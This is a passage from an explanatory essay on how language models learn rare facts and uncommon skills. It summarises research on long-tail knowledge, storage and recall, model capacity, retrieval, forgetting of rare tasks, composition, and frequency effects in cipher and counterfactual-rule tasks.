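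*AA-Omniscience* (2025) adopted a milder version, which subtracts one point for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

Better scoring would help users by making models more likely to indicate when they lack a fact, but it wouldn't supply the missing facts.

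### Accuracy and the number of documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's knowledge depends on its training text. They used software to identify the people, places and things in each document of several large text collections. For a question such as where Dante was born, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is rough, since a third of the 300 documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

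BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when its training data contained about 10 relevant documents, and over 55% when it contained about 10,000. The questions with few documents don't seem to have been harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on those questions. Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many documents, so the documents probably caused the higher accuracy.

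They then plotted accuracy on rare questions, those with fewer than 100 relevant documents, against the size of the BLOOM models. Extending the line suggested that a model would need more than 10^18 weights to match human accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives 10^15.) Using different text collections wouldn't help much either, because the same facts tended to be rare in all of them.

That extrapolation runs nearly seven orders of magnitude past the largest BLOOM model, and it now looks far too pessimistic. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 201 models about 1,300 questions at seven levels of obscurity, such as when a little-known institution was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. GPT-5.5 got 83% overall and 67% at the second-hardest level. The leading models got only 22 to 28% at the hardest level, and some of those correct answers were probably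 lucky guesses. Li roughly estimates that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 to 15 trillion weights. Kandpal and colleagues used different questions, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of five orders of magnitude or more between GPT-5.5's estimated size and the extrapolated one.

Across the 93 open models of known size that Li used for calibration, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. Part of this trend comes from how Li built the test. Li set each question's level by which of six increasingly capable models first answered it correctly, and dropped questions that one of the six got right but a stronger one missed. The scoring also gives no credit for declining to answer. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, which Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals.

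Accuracy still depends on how often a fact appears in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that nanochat, a small open model, was more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers had over 50 supporting documents as on those with one to five.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even if it has learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer and asking it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there).

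GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34% directly. The definitions exaggerate this difference, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tests, but as directly recalled only if it passed all four recall tests. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones. The definitions can't explain this gap, because they were the same for rare and popular facts.

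When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly. This helped Gemini 3 Pro most with rare facts. None of the questions required multi-step deduction, so the extra text probably helped the models recall stored facts.

Pretraining trains a model to complete passages, so these models probably already have a low loss on most such facts. Much of the knowledge that a chatbot seems to lack may therefore not be part of the loss gap. However, other websites may mention the subject of even an unpopular Wikipedia page many times.

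*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public, with multiple-choice questions about people and things whose names appeared in that text exactly once. The models answered 54% of questions about rare facts correctly, while a simple classifier applied to their internal activity scored 84%. This suggests that a model can retain usable information from one mention. The classifier's score is weaker evidence than correct answers from the models would be, because the classifier was itself trained and might have picked up on other clues.

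### Is there enough room?

A larger model might recall more rare facts because it has more room to store them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this capacity by training models on biographies of invented people. They generated the facts at random, so they could calculate how many bits the facts contained. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varying words, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per weight. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per weight.

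Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. The information in such a string is known exactly, so they could calculate how much a model had stored by subtracting the bits still needed to encode the string with the model's help. With more strings in the training data, the amount stored rose and then levelled off. One model with 6.9 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, and the average for the GPT-style models was about 3.6 bits per weight.

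A birthday takes 8.5 bits to store (the base-2 logarithm of 365). The table shows how many birthdays a model with 7 billion weights could hold if it stored nothing else, ignoring the space for the names.

| Training conditions | Bits per weight | Total bits | Birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, model full | 3.6 | 25 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1,000 exposures per fact | 2 | 14 billion | 1.6 billion |
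| 100 exposures | 1 | 7 billion | 820 million |
| 100 exposures, amid seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 350 million | 41 million |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, so by that estimate even a fairly small model has plenty of room. But the last row is closer to real training, where useful facts are mixed with a lot of other text. When seven out of eight training tokens were junk, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. When the useful documents carried a special marker, models stored half as much as without the junk, perhaps because they learned which documents were worth storing.

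The number of exposures is a more serious obstacle. A fact that appears 15 times in a corpus would need about seven passes to reach 100 exposures. One that appears once would need 100 passes, far more than the number after which repeating a whole corpus stops helping. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of invented people into a billion tokens of web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their small models rarely learned facts that they had seen eight times or fewer. Larger models must need fewer exposures, because they have learned so many of Wikipedia's obscure facts.

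Lu and Zhang also found that such differences barely show up in the loss curve. When they trained the same model with 4-bit arithmetic, which uses less compute, its loss on ordinary web text rose by only about 2%, but it needed 1.52 times as many exposures to recall the same facts.

Still, size seems to limit knowledge in practice. Li found no clear improvement over time in the factual knowledge of open models of a fixed size released between September 2023 and June 2026. Others have reported that the number of weights needed for a given ability on reasoning benchmarks halves every three and a half months. If factual knowledge had followed that trend, scores would have risen by about 15 points a year. Better training methods can fit a general skill into fewer weights, but they can't do much to compress a list of unrelated dates.

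Morris and colleagues saw a related difference on real text. Once the training text held more information than a model could store, the model kept fewer details of individual documents and learned more general patterns. Branwen's argument for scaling relies on this switch, but it doesn't help a model learn facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from general patterns.

### Looking facts up

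One objection is that a model doesn't need to store rare facts if it can look them up. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. Chatbots that search the web do much the same.

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues gave models from the GPT-Neo family a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question. Accuracy rose dramatically, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones. Supplying three passages found by an ordinary keyword search also improved accuracy at every level of rarity, and most for the rarest facts. This takes far fewer resources than adding weights. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can be worth consulting even if it contains only the model's own training text, since the model may not have stored all of it.

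For most practical purposes, this resolves the worry about arbitrary facts. It also changes the prediction task, because a birthday that adds 5.9 nats to the loss without help adds almost nothing when the date appears a few lines earlier. The model's loss gap without that help is unchanged, but it matters less.

But retrieval is also less reliable for rare facts. The keyword search was slightly worse at finding passages about them, and *NanoKnow* found that even when the model was given supporting text, it was generally more accurate on answers that had been common in its training data. If a search returns nothing useful, a model that was rewarded for guessing may still guess. Some facts also aren't in any document the system can reach.

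Looking up a birthday works well because the document contains the whole answer. A search could also find the 15 unusual legal disputes in the earlier example, but the model would still need the skill to apply them to a sixteenth, and it may have had equally few chances to learn that skill.

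## Rare tasks in small and large models

A model can learn a birthday from a single announcement, but learning a skill usually takes several examples. If the examples are rare, the model has to retain what it learned from one until the next appears. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that small models fail to do this because training on common text erases what they learned, while larger models keep enough of it to build on.

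### What more text could teach a small model

Huang and colleagues divide a large model's advantage in loss into the part a smaller model could match with more text and the part it couldn't match even with unlimited text.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of how small a model can be and still match a larger one by training on more text. Under the refit, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a gap of 0.157 nats. A model half its size would have a gap of 0.104 nats with unlimited text, and could match Chinchilla with about 3.6 trillion tokens. A model a tenth of its size would have a gap of 0.18 nats even with unlimited text, so it could never match Chinchilla. The cutoff is about 11 billion weights.

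In their version of the argument, Huang and colleagues say that the gap shrinks as N^−0.46 with unlimited text, but as N^−0.34 when a developer divides computing power optimally between model size and text. The first exponent looks like a mistake, since the published Chinchilla fit gives −0.34 in both cases. Their conclusion still holds, because unlimited text only roughly halves a well-trained model's gap, and a large enough difference in model size outweighs that.

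A formula for the average loss can't show which tasks the smaller model would fail to learn, so Huang and colleagues ran experiments to find out.

### Which tasks a small network leaves out

The first experiments used 32 artificial tasks. In each one, a network receives 1,024 random numbers and has to reproduce a particular group of them, some of which count more towards the score than others. No two tasks use the same numbers, so learning one doesn't help with another. Before answering, the network has to compress all its input into N numbers, where N is its width. The tasks' frequencies follow a power law, and in one set of runs the rarest task made up 0.25% of the examples.

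Huang and colleagues proved that the best network of a given width keeps the inputs with the highest utility, where

utility = how often the task comes up × how much the input counts in that task

Suppose there are only two tasks, which make up 99% and 1% of the examples. In both, the inputs have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The common task's ninth input has a utility of 0.99/81, or 0.0122, and its tenth has 0.0099. The rare task's most important input has 0.01. A network of width 9 therefore learns the common task's nine most important inputs and nothing about the rare task. At width 10 it also learns the rare task's most important input, though a width of 1 would be enough for that if the rare task were the only one.

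The trained networks closely matched this prediction. Wider networks learned rarer tasks, and longer training did not make up for a lack of width. Most runs lasted 100,000 steps, but Huang and colleagues extended some to a million. On tasks that a network had no room for, its loss stayed near what it would get by always guessing the average.

### How common tasks overwrite a rare one

The ranking by utility describes where training ends up. Huang and colleagues also explain how it gets there:

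1. A batch that contains the rare task changes the weights in a way that reduces the loss on it.
2. Many batches of common tasks follow. A small network still makes large errors on these tasks, so they cause large changes to the same weights and undo the earlier one.
3. A larger network has already learned the common tasks well. Its errors on them are small, so they change the weights very little.
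4. When the rare task comes up again, the larger network starts from what it kept, and the small one starts almost from scratch.

In the simplest case, two tasks compete for a single unit of the network. Each step on the common task multiplies what the unit has learned about the rare task by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change. If η is 0.01, the unit keeps 82% after 10 such steps, 13% after 100 and practically nothing after 1,000.

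To separate forgetting from a shortage of examples, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missing examples into one batch. Every network therefore saw the same number of rare-task examples overall. The narrow networks learned a little from each batch and forgot it before the next, while the wide ones accumulated what they learned.

### Invented tasks in ordinary text

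Huang and colleagues then trained five OLMo language models, with 7 million to 4.7 billion weights, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one invented task, the model is given two of these tokens and must predict a third that indicates whether the first number is smaller. In the other, it must predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, minus 100 if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers used half for training and half for testing, so a model that only looked up its training pairs would fail on the test pairs.

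The tasks ranged in frequency from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned much rarer tasks than the smaller ones did, and also did well on the test pairs. Addition was harder, and only larger models trained on it frequently went from memorising the training pairs to answering new ones.

With 10 to 100 examples of the comparison task per batch, models with equal loss on ordinary text had about equal loss on the task, whatever their size. At one example per batch, or about one token in 4 million, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off, one size after another, while the larger models kept improving. Two models with the same loss on ordinary text could then differ in whether they had learned the task.

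Here too, the models did worse on the task when the researchers inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one example in every batch, although short gaps made almost no difference.

The direct evidence of overwriting is weaker. Huang and colleagues compared the direction in which ordinary text pushed certain weights with the direction that would have improved the comparison task. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the average was 0.10 for a model with 29 million weights and practically 0 for one with 1.3 billion. The small model's values also varied widely between batches. Huang and colleagues interpret its result as interference, but a positive average means that ordinary text slightly helped with the task on average, so only the variation between batches could have interfered.

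The rarest situations in real text are also far rarer than any task in these experiments. The rarest invented task came up once in ten batches. With batches of 4 million tokens, something that accounts for one token in a trillion comes up about once in 250,000 batches. We don't know whether a model of any size could retain a half-learned skill for that long between examples.

### More text, more weights or more examples

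If ordinary pretraining works this way, training a small model on more text of the same kind won't teach it the rare tasks it hasn't learned. It would see more rare examples, but they would be just as far apart, and common text would keep overwriting what it learned from them, while a larger model would retain more.

Developers could also make the rare task more common, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be more efficient than enlarging the model. In the two-task example, raising the rare task's share from 1% to 5% would reduce the width needed from 10 to 5. Their results on spacing suggest that spreading the examples evenly through training would also help.

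However, adding examples may not work when a more common pattern contradicts the rare one. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) tested whether small models continue "Sue cried because" with "she", even though "he" is more common overall. After 925 training steps, a model with 11.5 million weights, trained on web text, got 94% of such cases right, but after about 3,500 steps it got almost none right. The relevant examples were still in the training text, and the loss curve showed no sign of the change. The smaller Pythia models also learned the rare pattern and then lost it, but those with 410 million weights or more kept it. These results fit Huang and colleagues' account and come from models trained on natural text.

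Li and Sreedhar then added more examples of the rule to the web text, at up to three times the rate that had been enough for the model to keep the rule in TinyStories. The model still lost the rule, even when they concentrated the examples before the point of collapse. The test was demanding because the added sentences used different names from the test sentences. They tried this with only one rule and one very small model, so the result does little to rule out that adding examples would work in larger models.

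Rare patterns in natural text often resemble common ones, which can make them easier to learn than the invented tasks. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* by Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked at phrases like "a beautiful five days", which break the usual rule that "a" goes with a singular noun. Related constructions helped models trained on modest amounts of text learn the pattern, even when the text contained no examples of it. Huang and colleagues chose tasks with little connection to the rest of the text, so their results may overstate how hard it is to learn a typical rare task.

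### What a model learns when it keeps a rare task

Huang and colleagues also examined a model that had mastered the comparison task and found a single direction in its internal activity that arranged the 100 tokens in order. They then replaced one token's position along this direction with another's, and 96% of the time the model's answer changed as the rule predicts. So the model had learned an ordering. Storing an ordering of 100 tokens takes about 525 bits, while storing 5,000 yes-or-no answers separately takes 5,000 bits.

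Huang and colleagues conclude that memorisation can support generalisation, because a model that retains individual examples for longer can learn what they have in common. But this is still far from general reasoning. Every test pair consisted of tokens that the model had already seen in other pairs, and it could not place a 101st token without examples of it. A sixteenth unusual legal dispute may require a different ability, for example combining a rule from one earlier case with an exception from another.

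### Combining pieces seen only once

*Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies when a model can combine rare things it has never seen together. In the paper's mathematical setting, each training example contains a few features out of a very large number, and its label is the sum of those features' values plus random noise. This resembles a shopping receipt that lists the items but shows only the total price.

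Suppose hundreds of receipts show that bread costs £2 and milk costs £1. Saffron appears once, on a £9 receipt with bread, so it must cost £7. Truffle oil also appears once, on a £13 receipt with milk, so it must cost £12. A customer who buys saffron and truffle oil will pay £19, although no receipt lists both. But if the two had appeared only together, on one receipt for £19, nobody could tell how to divide the total. Zhou and colleagues' learner picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared values, so it would price them at £9.50 each and get the total wrong whenever a customer bought just one of them.

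Their theorem bounds the extra error on a new combination of t features, each seen exactly once, by about σ² × t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. Without noise, the learner recovers the exact values of nearly all the features it has seen. The proof works like the receipts example. Many training examples contain only common features, which is enough to determine the values of those features. Most of the others contain just one rare feature, whose value is what remains after subtracting the values of the common ones.

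The theorem therefore requires that rare features seldom appear together. If their frequencies follow a power law, the exponent has to be above 1, or above 2 if the labels are noisy. In simulations with 1,000 examples and 10,000 features, errors rose when the exponent was 1. The result may not apply to text, because English word frequencies don't quite meet the condition, as was also the case for Hutter's learner, and a page can easily contain several rare things.

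Zhou and colleagues also trained neural networks to add three handwritten digits from images. They included ten characters from other alphabets in the training data, each assigned a value and shown exactly once. They then tested the networks on new combinations that contained two of these characters.

| How the network combined the images | Test loss after memorising the training data | Test loss with strong weight decay |
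|---|---|---|
| Processed each separately, then added the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processed each separately, then used a trained linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processed each separately, then used a small trained network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixed all three from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

The networks that processed the images separately did much better when they had memorised the rare characters. The one that mixed the images failed either way, even though it had also memorised its training data. The first group's design helped a lot, because it already divided the problem into three parts, one of which had addition built in. The test also reused the exact images from training, so the networks didn't have to recognise a new drawing of a rare character.

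Storing rare pieces therefore helps a model form new combinations only if it can separate the pieces and put them together. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with real scientific data. When more of the training facts appeared only once, language models produced more correct chemical formulas and DNA changes that they couldn't have seen before. However, the paper's theory doesn't require the models to combine stored facts, and it predicts more false proposals along with the correct ones.

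### Combining facts in language models

Language models don't automatically combine the facts they store. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained existing models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". The models recalled the separate facts perfectly. But when asked to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything else, they did no better than chance, even though their training included hundreds of similar questions with answers. They usually succeeded if they could write out the intermediate step. They could also answer without it if both facts had appeared in the same document, or if one was a real fact learned in pretraining.

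One possible reason is that text passes through a network's layers once, in order. If the model stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage to Hay, that earlier layer has already run by the time the model identifies Hay as Russ's spouse. Balesni and colleagues tried training the two kinds of fact into the right layers, but the models still failed, so the order of the layers can't be the whole explanation.

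Newer models are much better at answering multi-step questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. According to *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, GPT-6 Astra can manage four or five steps, even when some of them depend on fairly rare facts. The post suggests that passing information through the same layers repeatedly may help a lot, because it gives the model several chances to look up a fact.

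Recall still seems to be a large part of the difficulty. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large open models correctly answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions from memory, although they knew every fact involved. With the facts in the prompt, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. In the experiments of *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026), models only began to combine two facts from the prompt without written reasoning in the largest pretraining runs, with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens. They mostly lost this ability when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

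## Familiar tasks in unusual forms

A pupil who can multiply 24 by 17 can also multiply 23 by 17, because the method is the same. Researchers have tested language models on this principle by keeping the steps of a task fixed and varying how common its numbers, wording or answer is in ordinary text. A model that reliably applies the right method should do about equally well on the common and uncommon versions, while one that has mostly stored common cases should do worse on the uncommon ones. The models of 2022 and 2023 did much worse on the uncommon versions, sometimes going from mostly right to almost always wrong.

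### Common and uncommon numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appears in the training text. Then they showed the model two solved problems and gave it a new one, such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100, and the second was between 1 and 50. They measured the effect of frequency as the accuracy for the most common tenth of first numbers minus the accuracy for the least common tenth.

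The difference was 78 percentage points for multiplication, where the model got only 36% of problems right overall, and 17 points for addition, where it got 88% right. Even the less common numbers appeared millions of times in the training text, so the model had plenty of opportunity to learn what they meant.

Common numbers are often small or round, and anyone finds it easier to multiply by 10 than by 83. This probably accounts for some of the difference, and Razeghi and colleagues don't claim that frequency caused all of it. But the model was also over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying 24 than 23, which is harder to explain by size or roundness.

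They also asked the model to convert decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight solved examples, it got 99.6% right. Once it had mastered the rule, it did no measurably worse on uncommon numbers than on common ones.

### Decoding a cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted such differences from how developers train language models. ("Autoregression" is another name for next-token prediction.) They argued that a model trained to predict likely text will do better on common tasks and likely answers, even when probability should be irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short, exact procedure can solve.

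The main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at A after Z. With a shift of 13, "time" becomes "gvzr", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "vkog". Decoding means moving each letter back by the same number of places, so the method is identical for all 25 possible shifts. But shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are far more common in web text than the others. Writers use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

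The researchers told GPT-4 which shift they had used, gave it an example and asked it to decode sentences from a news site. It got 82% right with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It got fewer than 3% right with each of the 22 less common shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2.

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Less common version | Accuracy |
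|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Applying a formula | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | × 7/5, + 31 | 0% |
| Writing Pig Latin | "frogs" becomes "ogsfray" | 39% | The same, but ending in "-uv" | 13% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

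Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 had no particular trouble sorting numbers in descending order (last row), so the reversal itself can't explain its difficulty sorting words in reverse alphabetical order.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues then kept the shift at 13 and changed how likely the decoded sentence was. One set contained ordinary sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they replaced some words with unlikely ones, and for a third, they also shuffled the words. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 51% on the ordinary sentences to 13% on the shuffled ones.

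When a single word in a message was changed, GPT-4 often changed it back. For example, it decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own". It could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

Bayes' rule gives a possible explanation:

probability of a decoding, given the cipher text ∝ probability of the cipher text, given that decoding × probability of the decoding

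The first factor on the right depends on the cipher, and the second on how likely the sentence is in general. The second can affect the answer only if knowledge of the cipher is imperfect, because with perfect knowledge the first factor is zero for every wrong decoding.

Suppose the cipher text ends in "bjy", which stands for "owl". A model that is slightly unsure of the letters might treat "bjy" as 50 times as likely to stand for "owl" as for "own". But after "a bridge of their", "own" might be 1,000 times as likely as "owl". The odds are then 20 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. If the model knew the letters well enough to raise the 50 to 100,000, the odds would be 100 to 1 in favour of "owl". (These numbers are invented, and McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models literally carry out this calculation.)

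A model that can't reliably decode the letters predicts better by favouring "own", because "own" is nearly always right. Training for a lower loss therefore encourages this bias until the model can decode the cipher well enough to do without it.

### Changing the rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of eleven familiar tasks, including addition, which they set in other number bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches 9. To add 25 and 36, you add 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over. You write 2 and carry 1, which gives 62, compared with 61 in base 10.

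They told GPT-4 which base to use and to think step by step. To check that it understood the instruction, they also asked it for the next number after a given one, and in base 9 it answered 90% of these questions correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the sums.

| Base | Two-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples | Four-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 99.9% | 24.0% |
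| 9 | 38.6% | 88.4% | 14.6% |
| 10 (ordinary) | 98.2% | 99.9% | 83.4% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 86.9% | 8.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 88.7% | 9.1% |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 added two-digit numbers more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10.

Other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly worked out the results of 73.5% of a set of Python programs, but only 24.8% when the researchers told it that list positions start at 1, as in some other programming languages, instead of 0. In chess, it correctly judged whether a four-move opening was legal 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops had swapped starting squares, that fell to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises contradicted common sense.

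An altered task may also be harder in itself. Wu and colleagues point out that sums in base 9 tend to have more digits, and that base 11 has an extra digit symbol. But these small differences can hardly explain a fall from 98.2% to 38.6%.

In base 10, GPT-4's accuracy fell much less as the numbers got longer, which Wu and colleagues attribute to memorised sums. Memorisation is a better explanation for two-digit sums than for four-digit ones, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. GPT-4 had therefore probably learned a fairly reliable method for base 10.

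The improvement after 16 worked examples is also hard to explain by memorisation. There are 5,184 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers in base 9, so 16 examples can't supply many of the answers. GPT-4 must have adapted a method it already had, though it used that method badly when given only the instructions. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks usually did better on the altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

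### What changed with o1

Writing out intermediate steps helped GPT-4 decode ciphers, but the model still did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 2. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested the preview on a selection of the same tasks.

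The disadvantage on less common tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1 got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones. But near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When sorting words that all began with "i", o1 did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but worse with 12 when the answer was an unlikely one.

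o1 still did much worse when the correct answer was unlikely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy fell from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely, a drop of 45 percentage points. GPT-4's drop the year before was 38 points, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4 answered without writing out any steps and its low scores left less room for a drop. Still, although o1 was much more accurate overall, it was no less sensitive to how likely the answer was.

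OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought but reveals its length, which gives another measure of difficulty. On all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to write more when the answer was unlikely. It also wrote far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though it got nearly all of both right, so the less common version still took more work.

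McCoy and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect might persist. The chain of thought is generated text, so each step may drift towards likely wording. A model that compares several lines of reasoning may also choose the one that leads to the more plausible answer. As one remedy, they propose letting the model run code. A short program that moves each letter back 13 places gives "owl" whenever the cipher text encodes "owl", even if another word would be more likely.

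### Newer models

Later tests give less information about the size of the effect. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) tested shift ciphers on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't write a long chain of thought before answering. The model's accuracy was about the same on the first, second and third letters of its output only when the shift was 3 and the text was ordinary English. The paper suggests that the model may have memorised how common words look under Caesar's cipher.

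*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six recent models could work out the consequences of imaginary changes to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the consequences tend to follow from stable mechanisms. Besides unfamiliarity, there are other reasons long chains of consequences are difficult, so these scores don't show how much unfamiliarity contributes.

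For o1, most of the drop in performance on less common tasks had disappeared, but the drop for unlikely answers was still large. It is uncertain how much of either drop remains in the strongest models of late 2026. Even a model that produces new results in mathematics could do better on familiar problems than on unfamiliar ones. To measure the remaining difference, researchers would need matched versions of tasks that are hard enough for the models to make mistakes, and they should count the tokens the models use on each version.

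### Tracing answers to training documents

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of how a model arrives at its answers. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) looked for the training documents that most affected particular answers. They studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights.

Like Zheng and Jiang, they couldn't retrain a model for every document, so they estimated how much removing a document would change the probability of an answer:

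1. They calculated how a document would push each of the model's weights during training.
2. They adjusted this for the way the weights affect the loss together, using an approximation.
3. They compared the result with the changes that would make the model's answer more likely.

A document gets a high positive score if training on it pushed the weights in a direction that favours the answer. To check the scores, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a smaller, later stage of training and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

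For each model, the researchers chose 40 factual questions, such as what year a library opened, and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions had to be simple enough for the models to answer reliably. They included two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. The researchers then scored 5 million training documents of 512 tokens each and examined the 500 highest-scoring documents for each question.

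For factual questions, those 500 documents contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, even when the researchers counted answers to separate steps spread over several documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found documents in the sample but outside the top 500 that contained the result of a step, so missing answers don't fully explain the low figures.

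The high-scoring documents for mathematical questions often demonstrated a method instead. For all 20 questions about slopes, the larger model's top 100 included a document that showed how to calculate a slope, either as a formula or in computer code. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even though the numbers differed. The researchers mostly didn't find this pattern for questions that looked similar but needed no calculation.

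This is good evidence that the models had learned methods for these problems, but the 5 million documents are a small random sample of the training text, so the documents that mattered most might not be among them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely because the methods in the top documents were so clearly relevant. They also looked only at elementary mathematics, and their calculation left out the parts of the network that pass information between tokens.

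Documents that helped with slope problems mostly didn't help with the other kinds of problem, so this is evidence of several specific skills rather than one general ability to reason. Code may be an exception, because it was unusually influential for all the mathematical tasks.

### Recitation or an unreliable rule

Ruis and colleagues' result is consistent with the cipher experiments, though the two may seem to conflict. If a model learns a method from documents that demonstrate it, it should be better at methods that many documents demonstrate. Its accuracy would then depend on how often the method is demonstrated, even if the model had stored no answers.

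GPT-4's results with ciphers look like a case of this. It decoded many news sentences that it had probably never seen in cipher, so it wasn't reciting whole sentences. But it failed at a shift of 2, so it hadn't learned to count back any given number of letters either. The simplest explanation is that it had memorised a separate table of 26 letters for each of the three common shifts, which would let it decode new text but not new shifts.

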